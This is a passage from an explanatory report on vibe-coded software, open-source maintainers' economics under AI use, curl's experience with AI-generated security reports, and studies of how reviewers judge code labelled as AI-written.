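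| Group (335 projects each) | Contain tests | Have files for running checks automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described vibe-coded | 52.8% | 43.6% |
| Similar projects | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| Recently popular | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| Most popular on GitHub | 94.6% | 91.9% |

The fairest comparison is with similar projects, because popular projects have larger teams and many more users and would be expected to do better than almost any small project. Tests were 4.2 percentage points less common in vibe-coded projects than in similar ones, but this gap could easily be chance. The data are consistent with anything from about 12 points less common to 3 points more common. Among projects that had tests, the median was 13 test files for vibe-coded projects and 15 for similar ones, compared with more than 200 in each group of popular projects.

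The share of vibe-coded projects that contain tests rose from 18.2% for those created in February and March 2025 to 72.2% for those created in October and November 2026. Age cannot explain the rise, because older projects had more time to add tests. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents increasingly write tests for their own use without being asked. The way projects were selected may exaggerate the trend, though. A project created in October 2026 had to earn five stars within weeks to be included, and projects that attract attention so quickly may be better made than average.

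Hora and colleagues did not assess whether the projects' tests were any good. Their sample also cannot show how many projects people abandon, because they excluded abandoned and trivial projects by requiring five stars and leaving out those that owners had formally closed.

### Large programs built in a few days

A larger collection shows how quickly people build such software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) started with 74,800 GitHub repositories that bore traces of Claude Code or Lovable, and kept the 9,041 in which AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. Nearly all were websites or web applications. Unlike the study by Hora and colleagues, it did not rely on owners' descriptions of their projects, but it excluded projects with fewer than ten commits.

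The median project had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, more than three times the size of the recipe website in the experiment by Borg and colleagues. The time between the first and last commit had a median of 8.4 days, and was 30 days or less in 68% of projects and 90 days or less in 85%. The work came in bursts, with at least 25 commits in 64% of the projects. For projects finished within a day, the median rate was 316 commits per day, but this is scaled up from short sessions. For example, 26 commits in two hours works out to 312 per day.

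The 8.4-day span covers activity only up to the date the researchers collected their data, so it is not the lifespan of a vibe-coded app. A project that began a week before that date could not have a span of more than a week, and its owner might return to it later. Some owners will have stopped because they had finished what they wanted. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Hora and colleagues measured how long people keep vibe-coded projects going, so their results don't give an abandonment rate to compare with the 44% to 64% for scientific software. Measuring one would require taking a group of projects from the same month and checking each a year or two later.

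Deng and colleagues found working public links for 1,007 of the projects, or 11%, so at least those are open to use. They had AI agents audit 200 of the live web applications, checked the results by hand, and confirmed 1,186 security weaknesses. They found at least one in 91% of the applications, and about two-thirds of the weaknesses were serious or critical. There was no comparison group of live hand-written websites, so the 91% does not show how much of the problem is due to AI.

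The weaknesses matter for maintenance because each will remain until somebody fixes it. Deng and colleagues traced 50 weaknesses to temporary code that nobody had finished, and rated 90% of them serious or critical. In one live application, the sign-in code contained a note to add a password check later. Nobody did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that person. Another 110 weaknesses came from protection that the AI had added in one place but not in others, the same kind of mistake as the bookshop's missed refunds page. In one project, a new access check covered the newest part of the program but left 11 older entry points open.

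Someone who returned to these projects and asked a current AI model for a security review might well find many of these faults. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could already find them, since the audit used agents built on those models, but an abandoned application has no maintainer to request a review.

### Apps that one person builds for private use

AI can also reduce the harm that abandoned software does. Tom Scheinfeldt, who writes about digital tools for the humanities, had logged swimming workouts for years in an app called Commit Swimming. Its developers decided to phase out the version for individuals and focus on software for coaches. Scheinfeldt (2026) explains in *Vibe coding, one year later* that no other app could turn a typed description of a workout into data. Scheinfeldt therefore asked Claude to build a replacement, Swim Log, which does what the old app did and also records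 gym sessions and plans future workouts.

A few years ago, someone in that position would have had to put up with a worse app or find a programmer. Scheinfeldt set up the hosting but did not look at any code, and has since replaced a notes app and a paper planner in the same way. When something needs changing, Scheinfeldt asks Claude to do it. As long as that works, the user of a private app doesn't need a maintainer in the usual sense. But the user does need the AI service and the hosting company to stay in business, and a private app that holds personal data online may have the same security holes that Deng and colleagues found.

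Private tools also make it harder to count abandoned projects. If Scheinfeldt stops swimming and never touches Swim Log again, nobody else loses anything. But if its code were in a public repository, it would count as abandoned under the twelve-month rule. The rule suits the App Store better, because publishing an app there invites strangers to rely on it.

Scheinfeldt thinks AI works best for this kind of personal software. When building an earlier app for other academics, Scheinfeldt relied on personal preferences rather than listening to users, and now worries that much of the software people are making to sell has the same weakness. An app built that way may not attract users, and its maker would then have little reason to maintain it.

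Fleishman's own app falls between the two cases. It warns Mac owners when a disk is filling up, and Fleishman wrote it with Claude after a reader asked for such a tool and no suitable one existed. It took dozens of hours of debugging and refinement, and Fleishman has added features that users requested. The app is free and has brought in less than $80 in tips, so future updates depend mostly on Fleishman's goodwill, just as many open-source projects depend on the goodwill of volunteers.

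## How AI coding affects the people who maintain open-source software

Commercial products depend on that goodwill too. A company that makes a banking app relies on libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs can use, for tasks such as opening an encrypted connection or reading a date. Most of the common libraries are open source. The average application uses more than 1,100 open-source components, according to the technology company Kapernikov, which also cites an estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software without them.

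Anyone may copy an open-source library for free, so its maintainers need some other reward. Some work for companies that rely on the code. A 2024 survey estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' time. Others benefit indirectly, because a popular project builds its author's reputation and can lead to a better job. People who read the documentation may go on to buy support or a paid version with more features, and people who report bugs may later become contributors.

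These indirect rewards depend on people dealing with the project themselves, but coding agents increasingly do that for them. An agent reads the documentation, installs the library and works around its bugs. The person who asked for the program may never learn the library's name. The agent may also choose the library. When Amplifying recorded which tools Claude Code picked, it mentioned Redux, a well-known library for web apps, 23 times but never made it the first choice.

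### An economic model of free libraries

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, ask what happens to the supply of free libraries as more people use them through AI. They answer with an economic model, a set of equations describing how developers and users would behave, and not by following real projects. In the model, people make decisions in this order:

1. A developer pays to build a package without knowing how good it will turn out. Most packages are mediocre and a few are excellent.
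2. Once the quality is clear, the developer decides whether to share the package. Sharing has a fixed cost, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep, so only packages that will attract enough users are worth sharing.
3. Each user picks the package that suits them best. Better packages get more users.
4. The user then works with the package directly or lets an AI tool do so.

A developer's return is the number of users multiplied by a reward per user, which stands for reputation, job offers, support contracts and any other benefits users bring. Developers keep joining until the expected return just covers the cost of building. They also use each other's packages, so a better supply of software makes new packages cheaper to build.

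The number of shared packages then follows a simple rule:

packages shared are proportional to reward per user ÷ cost of sharing

In Koren and colleagues' economic model, halving developers' reward per user halves the number of packages. Even without AI, developers in the model create fewer packages than would be best for society, because they receive only a small share of the value they create. The estimated benefit to users is roughly 1,000 times what developers spend.

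### What AI changes in the short and long run

In the model, the share of users who go through AI depends on how useful AI is compared with direct use (ζ) and on how readily people switch between the two (θ):

share using AI = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

If AI is exactly as useful as direct use, half of users choose it. With θ at 3, one of the paper's preferred values, an AI tool that is about a third more useful attracts 70% of them. That has two effects:

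- Packages become easier to use. On average, users get 49% more out of each one, and new software costs developers 12% less to build.
- Maintainers lose the users who no longer come to them. If only direct users bring any reward, the reward per user falls by 70%.

In the short run, developers have adopted AI but users still deal with projects directly, so only the first effect operates. In the long run, both effects operate. The table applies the paper's formulas and preferred values to a case where 70% of use goes through AI and 30% (0.3) is direct.

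| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 0.3^(−0.125) = 1.16 (+16%) | 0.3^1.125 = 0.26 (−74%) |
| Packages shared | no change | 0.30 (−70%) |
| Average quality of shared packages | 0.3^(−0.042) = 1.05 (+5%) | 0.3^0.042 = 0.95 (−5%) |
| Users' benefit (welfare) | 1.05 (+5%) | 0.3^0.375 = 0.64 (−36%) |

In the short run, making software easier to build brings in more developers, but they compete for the same users. A project must therefore be better to be worth sharing, so the number of shared packages stays the same and their quality improves. The extra projects never reach users, and Koren and colleagues connect them with complaints about worthless AI code on GitHub.

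In the long run, each package is 49% more useful to the people who use it, but users have 70% fewer packages to choose from and are less likely to find one that fits. Multiplying the factors for usefulness (1.49), quality (0.95) and choice (0.45) gives 0.64, a net loss of 36%.

Whether users end up worse off depends on one assumption, which is that people switch more readily between direct and AI use of the same package than between different packages. With σ for how easily one package replaces another, the long-run result is:

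users' benefit = (share of direct use)^(1.125 × (1/σ − 1/θ))

If θ is larger than σ, the exponent is positive and users lose; otherwise, if σ is larger, they gain. When the two ways of using a package are nearly interchangeable, many people switch to AI for a small improvement, so maintainers lose a lot of income while users benefit little. Koren and colleagues set θ at 3 or 4, based on experiments on programmers' gains from AI, and σ at about 1.5. The value for σ comes from research on video games because nobody has estimated it for open source. They think libraries are harder to swap than games, which would make the loss larger.

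Even without that assumption, the lost reward alone reduces the number of packages, as long as the cost of sharing stays the same.

### How much of the lost reward somebody would have to replace

Because software takes less work to build with AI, maintainers can lose some income without discouraging people from starting projects. But Koren and colleagues calculate that at 70% AI use, the reward per user can fall by no more than 11% before fewer people start them. To stay within that limit, each person who uses a package through AI would have to bring maintainers at least 84% of what a direct user brings. Alternatively, 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company licences.

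That target is stricter than users need. By the same equations, AI makes the remaining packages useful enough that users are no worse off until the reward per user has fallen by about 45%. To stay within that limit, people who use packages through AI would have to bring maintainers only about 35% of the reward that direct users bring. The number of packages could therefore shrink a good deal before the average user suffered, which is a milder conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

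The model also doesn't directly cover abandonment. It treats upkeep as a single cost to the developer when they share a package, so it leaves out developers who maintain a library for years and then stop. A maintainer who loses income after release might do that, and the companies using the library would keep running it without fixes.

### Whether attention is what pays maintainers

The clearest case that fits the model is Tailwind CSS, a library for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues quote its creator, Adam Wathan, who reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though the library was more popular than ever. Downloads had risen steadily. Under the model's assumptions, however, revenue should have fallen by the same percentage as visits. It fell about twice as far, so revenue per visit dropped by about two-thirds.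 AI tools may also be competing with the products Tailwind sells, such as ready-made page designs, and the model leaves out that competition.

The forum thread *who cleans up after the vibe coding party* quotes a magazine article that describes experiments by Koren's group with six coding models. Packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads but little of the engagement that sustains maintainers.

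Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level. AI isn't responsible for the whole decline, since the monthly number peaked at 207,000 in March 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Koren and colleagues cite better evidence of AI's part, a comparison with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. It found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. Still, a question on Stack Overflow shows at most that someone is interested in a library, and it earns the maintainer nothing.

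The argument is weakest in the step from attention to income. The model's worst case assumes that all rewards come from direct users. Koren and colleagues say that company and foundation funding is substantial but well short of the 84% that the model requires. They cite large enterprises' 69% share of the market for open-source services in 2022, but that figure describes who buys services, not where maintainers get their income.

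The model fits curl poorly and probably describes a business like Tailwind better. curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, and its maintainers estimate that it runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full time since 2019, funded by companies that buy support contracts. These customers presumably care more about secure releases than about whether their engineers read the manual. In *The pressure* (2026), a blog post, Stenberg gives love of the work as the main reason for doing open source, and a drop in website visits needn't affect that.

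### New packages keep coming

If the long-run prediction were already coming true, developers would be publishing fewer packages. Malo and colleagues counted the new packages in several public registries, where developers publish libraries for others to install. Average yearly growth in two of them was:

| Registry | Before ChatGPT | December 2022 to January 2025 | After coding agents arrived in February 2025 |
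|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

Growth also picked up in registries for Ruby and PHP after February 2025, whereas the model predicts that the number of shared packages will hold steady in the short run and fall in the long run. Agents may have made it easier to package and document code, while the model keeps that effort fixed. AI may also not yet have replaced enough direct use of packages for the long-run decline to show. In Python, the recent growth only brings the rate back to about where it was before ChatGPT.

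Many of the new packages may not be serious attempts. Malo and colleagues tried to screen those out, for instance by counting a Python project only if it had a second release within 90 days, and growth still sped up. But a second release within 90 days doesn't show that a project is still maintained a year later. Malo and colleagues warn that spam and changes in the registries' rules could have affected the counts, and that the timing cannot prove that agents caused the growth.

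In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, projects started after ChatGPT's release had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those started before it. The older projects have had more time to recruit, but losing one contributor does more harm to a project that has only four.

AI-written projects can also attract a lot of attention, which creates a lot of work for their maintainers. In autumn 2026 the Craft suite set out to replace Photoshop, Word and ten other commercial programs, and AI helped to write at least 61% of its commits. Within about two weeks, 2,075 outsiders had filed issues and 876 had opened pull requests.

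### Whether AI companies or sponsors could pay instead

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often the companies' tools use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. The tools already record which packages they load, so the obstacle is getting the companies to agree. Koren and colleagues also suggest grants, company sponsorship and licences that charge for access.

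Large users of open source have long had the chance to pay for it. Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years but has never sponsored the project or become a customer, as Stenberg notes in *25 years on Apple computers* (2026). He doesn't complain, because curl's licence allows this.

A better test came in July 2026, when curl's maintainers refused all reports of security flaws for a month but continued to support paying customers. Any company worried about this could have bought a support contract, but *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg's account of the month, reports that none did. Stenberg concludes that companies weren't worried. Companies may also have expected, correctly, that the maintainers would start accepting reports again in August.

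AI companies have so far offered help in kind. According to a post by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source. Anthropic also scans important projects for security flaws for free. This help can improve the code, but it doesn't pay anyone to deal with what the scans find.

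### Whether agents could do the upkeep

In the model, the number of packages also stays the same if the reward per user falls by 70% and agents cut the cost of sharing and maintaining packages by 70%.

Agents already do some maintenance work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that both young and mature projects use agents, and that bug fixes make up a large proportion of agent-assisted commits. Fang and colleagues compared projects before and after they adopted AI and found that the median number of bug-fix commits rose, though the average fell slightly. At Meta, engineers spent far less time on clean-up work when an agent drafted it.

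curl's experience suggests that the rest of a maintainer's job is harder to hand over. In autumn 2026 Stenberg came across two AI rewrites of curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents some common security mistakes. The people behind the later one say it cost $8,600. In a little over three weeks, agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Over the same weeks, curl's own team merged more than 300 commits, including about 200 bug fixes that neither rewrite had. The agents could work so fast partly because curl's documentation and thousands of tests told them exactly what to build. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do next, and users who find a problem need someone to tell.

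Stenberg acknowledges that the rewriters could convert each new curl commit as it appears, at about 11 a day. That would keep their copy current, but it would still depend on curl's maintainers.

### Worthless reports to curl in 2025

Besides drawing users away, AI can also add to maintainers' work, and at curl it did so through reports of security flaws, or vulnerabilities. From April 2019 curl paid people who found them, an arrangement known as a bug bounty, which it ran on a platform called HackerOne. Stenberg's blog gives these figures, collected in posts up to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*:

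| Period | Reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 15.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |

In the first half of 2025, about 20% of the reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, such as confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, in ways that were harder to spot.

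Bad reports were already common at curl, where 65% of all reports received up to late 2024 turned out not to be bugs. Most bad reports took a few minutes to dismiss, but a long and plausible one can take hours. Each one occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each. Two a week would therefore take 3 to 24 hours of the team's time in total, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

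In May 2025 Stenberg announced that people reporting vulnerabilities to curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that the project would ban anyone who sent slop (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). At that point curl had not received a valid report made with AI help. On 31 January 2026 it ended its bug bounty, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, hoping that people would stop sending invented ones if there was no money on offer. It also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting system, but that proved inadequate, and it returned to HackerOne in March.

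### Better reports, and far more of them, in 2026

When curl returned to HackerOne, low-quality reports had almost stopped. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) found that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%, and that more of the remaining reports described genuine bugs. Nearly every report now involved AI.

Ending the bounty may have driven off some of the worst reporters, but better AI models are probably the main reason for the change. Stenberg had already learned of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports by January, while the bounty was still running. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a February conference talk in which Stenberg said AI tools could find flaws that other tools had missed. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him in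 an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend.

The improvement increased the workload. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In the *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg described a day with 18 reports, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier. If each report took as long to handle as in 2025, one a day would require about 10 to 84 hours of work a week. A report of a real flaw takes longer than a false report, because someone also has to write the fix, work out which versions the flaw affects and publish an explanation.

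Other maintenance fell behind. In the *Daniel's week* email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg apologised to contributors for not merging more of their pull requests before the next release, and blamed the security reports. His wife had been worried about the long hours. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) then announced the July break, during which the maintainers rested and caught up on changes they had neglected. They feared a surge of reports when reporting reopened in August, but only seven came in the first week, one of which was a real, low-severity vulnerability, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 8 August 2026.

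The relief was temporary. From 26 October, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about twelve a year before the flood.

This doesn't mean that curl's code got worse, because people were using better tools to search existing code. Every confirmed report led to a fix. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was the third flaw since 2021 that the curl project had rated high in severity. Users who install the update are safer, but attackers can use the same kinds of tools to search for unfixed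 flaws.

Most of what AI finds in curl is minor. In November Anthropic's scanner sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, and the maintainers checked them all, as Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes:

| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The suggested fix for the last one would have created the weakness it described. Some other suggested fixes were nearly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Many of the bugs involved combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg thinks the reports were high quality but too readily labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. He is considering leaving the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

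curl may not be typical. It is old, famous and written in C, a language in which some serious mistakes are easy to make, and in 2025 its reports rose sharply while those to similar projects such as Ruby and Rails stayed flat. It also has people who work on it full time, which many smaller projects lack.

### Rules for AI contributions

Projects have responded to AI-written contributions in quite different ways:

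| Project | Rule | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024 | Copyright, quality and ethics |
| QEMU, which runs one computer system inside another | Declined AI-generated code from June 2025 | Whether contributors have the right to submit it |
| Fedora, another version of Linux | Allowed AI help from October 2025 if contributors take responsibility and disclose substantial use | Accountability |
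| KDE, a family of desktop programs | Left the decision to each program's maintainers | – |
| curl | Accepts AI-assisted work and bans people who send slop | Maintainers' time |

The KDE entry comes from a forum thread, *How much vibe coding is being used*. One participant argues that requiring people to disclose AI autocomplete would be ridiculous because it differs so little from older tools. Another replies that someone who couldn't have written the code without AI can't tell whether it is right.

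A ban on AI is hard to enforce because its use often leaves no trace. It is still useful to a project whose main worry is copyright, since contributors then take responsibility for where their code came from. If the main worry is reviewers' time, a ban would turn away good changes along with bad ones. Saffron (2025), who helps to run the forum software Discourse, writes in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that AI has made code easier to produce but not to review, so a contributor can spend minutes on a change that takes a maintainer far longer to check.

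Automatic checks can shift some of the reviewing work back to contributors. curl had no serious trouble with AI pull requests up to January 2026, and Stenberg credits the roughly 200 automated jobs that test every change. Nobody needs to look at a change until it passes. Projects with few tests don't have this filter. GitHub has also introduced policies and features to help projects deal with low-quality AI code (Mims, 2026, *Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code*, *Wall Street Journal*).

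Security reports are harder to turn away than code. A maintainer can close an unwanted pull request and the program stays as it was, but a flaw found by AI exists whether or not anyone reads the report. Some opponents of AI have urged Stenberg to ignore such reports, and he replies that this would leave users vulnerable. Curl's maintainers couldn't save work by refusing to record real but minor flaws either, because the public catalogue of security flaws has an appeals process and somebody else could list a flaw they had declined to list.

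## Do reviewers trust code less when they are told AI wrote it?

Fedora and curl both ask people to disclose some uses of AI. Disclosure might make reviewers more careful, but might also lead them to rate good code lower because AI helped write it. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about its effect. In a survey, most reviewers said they trust AI-written changes less than human ones, but in an experiment at Microsoft, engineers rated code about as highly when a note mentioned AI help as when the note said there was none.

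### What reviewers say about AI-written pull requests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They recruited developers from open-source projects, including some from the AIDev collection, and by advertising on LinkedIn. Nearly half of the respondents had reviewed code for more than seven years, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

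Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests mostly generated by AI. One pair of questions asked how much they initially trusted the code to be correct, from very low to very high. The AI pull requests got a lower rating than the human ones from 64.9% of respondents, the same rating from 24.3% and a higher rating from 10.9%. The typical gap was one step on the scale.

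| Reviewers' answers | Human pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Would approve once they had reasoned through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve once tests covered the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
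| Would stop reviewing if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Would stop reviewing if tests were missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |

Reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests in AI-written requests (65% against 52%), but less likely to accept tests as enough for approval. These answers are consistent if the agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that wrongly assumes the bookshop's tax rate is still 20% may write a test that expects 20%, and the test will pass.

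When asked what affected their trust in an AI-written change, 57.5% of reviewers chose the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% chose the tool's reputation. They also wanted changes of limited size. With any pull request, reviewers most often wanted a clear statement of its purpose and constraints. For AI-written requests, about a third wanted a summary of which parts the AI had generated, and about a third wanted a declaration such as "I can explain and maintain this change". Both were at least twice as popular as they were for human-written requests. The name of a future maintainer was no more popular for AI-written requests than for human-written ones, so reviewers seem to want somebody who understands the change and not just a name to contact. One respondent complained that with generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

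Rahman and colleagues did not test whether any of this evidence would restore trust or help reviewers find faults. They had 3,873 email addresses and received 261 responses, including some from LinkedIn, so people with strong views about AI may be over-represented. Respondents could also see that the questions compared AI with people, which may have encouraged them to report a difference.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar survey with the same problem. Reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI version lower than rated it higher, from 81 against 39 for added tests to 146 against 21 for refactoring. But the AI question always came second and asked about a further explanation from a human, so the paper treats the gaps as upper limits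 on the effect of AI authorship.

### Ratings of identical code with different labels

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four short code changes between 13 October and 10 November 2025, for a total of 1,788 reviews. They did not ask the engineers to compare code written with and without AI. Each change had an invented author, either a junior "Level 1" engineer or a much more senior "Principal" engineer. The commit message ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code".

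The researchers matched authors, AI notes and code at random, and each engineer saw all four combinations of seniority and AI use. Three of the changes contained a total of eight planted bugs. After each review, the engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, the author's competence and laziness, and whether they would recommend the author for a job. The researchers also counted the engineers' comments. The table gives effects in standard deviations, which compare a gap with how much the ratings normally vary.

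| Outcome | Effect of the AI note | Effect of a senior title |
|---|---|---|
| Author's competence | −0.034 (range −0.130 to +0.061) | +0.178* |
| Code's quality, readability and security | None detected | +0.148* |
| Author's laziness | None detected | None detected |
| Recommendation for a job | None detected | None detected |
| Number of comments | None detected | None detected |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. The bias towards senior authors is modest. A typical rating for a senior author would beat a little under 60% of the ratings for junior authors, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The code was identical, so the difference came from the author's job title alone. Butler and colleagues roughly estimate that a bias of this size could explain a third of the extra resistance that junior engineers meet in real code reviews at Google.

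The plausible range for the AI result includes a competence penalty of up to 0.13, nearly three-quarters of the effect of seniority. It excludes the larger penalty that Gai and colleagues found at a large Chinese technology company, which converts to about 0.28 on the same scale.

The experiment also made seniority more noticeable than AI use. The author's job title stayed at the top of the page, while the AI note was one sentence in the commit message. The first question after every review asked for the author's level, and none of the questions at that point asked about AI. Some engineers may therefore have overlooked the note, but at least some noticed it. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the note disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when the note ruled it out. The bias towards senior authors is well supported, but the evidence that seniority matters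 more than AI use is weaker.

Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot and employs most of the researchers, so its staff may hesitate to mark down AI use in a study their employer runs. The invitation reduces this risk because it described a study of how people approach code review and did not mention AI.

### How both results can hold

People's general attitude to AI code may differ from their judgement of code they have just read. Rahman and colleagues asked about trust at the start of a review, and Butler and colleagues asked for ratings at the end. A reviewer can start out suspicious, find nothing wrong with a short change and rate it as usual. The difference between the studies is not quite one of words versus actions, since most of the Microsoft results are ratings too, and only the number of comments records what the engineers did.

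Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers chose whether to accept a proposed change labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) found signs of bias against AI-written fixes. They showed 125 people, 111 of them Master's students, four real security flaws with two possible fixes for each. After each choice, they told participants, falsely, that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them choose again. AI models had written both. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few said its origin was the reason, but most ignored the information. Asking people to reconsider right after telling them who wrote the fixes may itself prompt them to switch.

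The two main studies also described AI's role differently. Rahman and colleagues asked about code generated mostly by AI, often acting as an agent. In the Microsoft experiment, every change had a named engineer who had used AI as a tool and could in principle explain the code and repair it later. Among the survey's reasons for stopping a review, unclear ownership grew most, which suggests that this difference matters. However, Singh and colleagues found no effect even though their label credited the AI itself.

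Reviewers' workplaces may also affect their bias against AI use. In the study by Gai and colleagues, only 41% of engineers had adopted the company's AI tool. Reviewers who had not adopted it rated AI users' competence 0.46 standard deviations lower, while those who had adopted it showed almost no bias (0.02). At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and most were comfortable with their managers knowing.

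Experience with AI code doesn't remove distrust in every setting, though. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, people who had reviewed more AI-written pull requests reported only a slightly smaller trust gap, and that link could be due to chance. But many of them worked on open-source projects, where an agent's pull request may come from a stranger, which is different from using an AI tool every day alongside colleagues who do the same.

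The best-supported explanation so far is that people's general attitudes to AI-written code differ from their judgements of particular code, because Singh and colleagues also found no effect from the AI label when people judged actual changes. The evidence is too weak to rule out the other two explanations.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One experiment could test all three. Researchers would first survey reviewers about their trust in AI code. Some weeks later, the same people would review identical code changes labelled at random as the work of an engineer alone, an engineer who had used AI, or an agent. Half the reviewers would come from workplaces where nearly everyone uses AI, and half from workplaces where few people do. The labels would need to be equally prominent, and researchers would ask reviewers at the end whether they had noticed them.

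| Main explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| General attitudes differ from judgements of actual code | Reviewers report low trust in the survey but treat all three labels alike |
| Reviewers distrust agents, not people who use AI | Approval falls only for changes labelled as an agent's work, in both kinds of workplace |
| Distrust fades where AI use is normal | Approval falls for both AI labels, but only in workplaces where few people use AI |

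Studies should give reviewers both sound and faulty changes, because a lower approval rate for code labeled as AI-written doesn't necessarily show bias. If reviewers who see the label reject more faulty changes and accept as many sound ones, the label has made them better reviewers. If they reject more of both, they have only become stricter. Besides ratings, researchers should record which faults reviewers find and how long they take.

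### What developers say in general surveys

Developers' overall trust in AI tools appeared to fall and then recover sharply, but the recovery mostly reflects a change in the question asked. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output and 46% distrusted it. The share who trusted it had been 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The most common complaint, from 66% of respondents, was that answers were "almost right, but not quite".

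Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% now have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But respondents in 2026 chose between statements about when they trust AI:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
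| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all four answers that include any trust. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI's accuracy in 2025 could easily choose the first of these in 2026 without having changed their mind. The share of people with a favourable view of AI tools, a measure that stayed more similar between the two years, rose much less, from 60% to 62%. Our World in Data notes that respondents are also not a random sample, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

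Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, and that only 48% always check it before committing it.

The 96% who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code to be correct include people who "somewhat" agreed. The 48% counts only those who "completely agreed" that they always check it, so it might leave out a developer who reads nearly every change but skips a one-line completion. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if the gap between distrust and checking looks wide. A more cautious reading is that few developers trust AI code without reservation, and many commit some of it unchecked.

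### Why people who distrust AI code still check it lightly

People decide whether to check a change by weighing the effort against the risk, and their general opinion of AI is only one part of that risk. A check is worth the time if:

chance of a fault × cost of the fault > time the check takes

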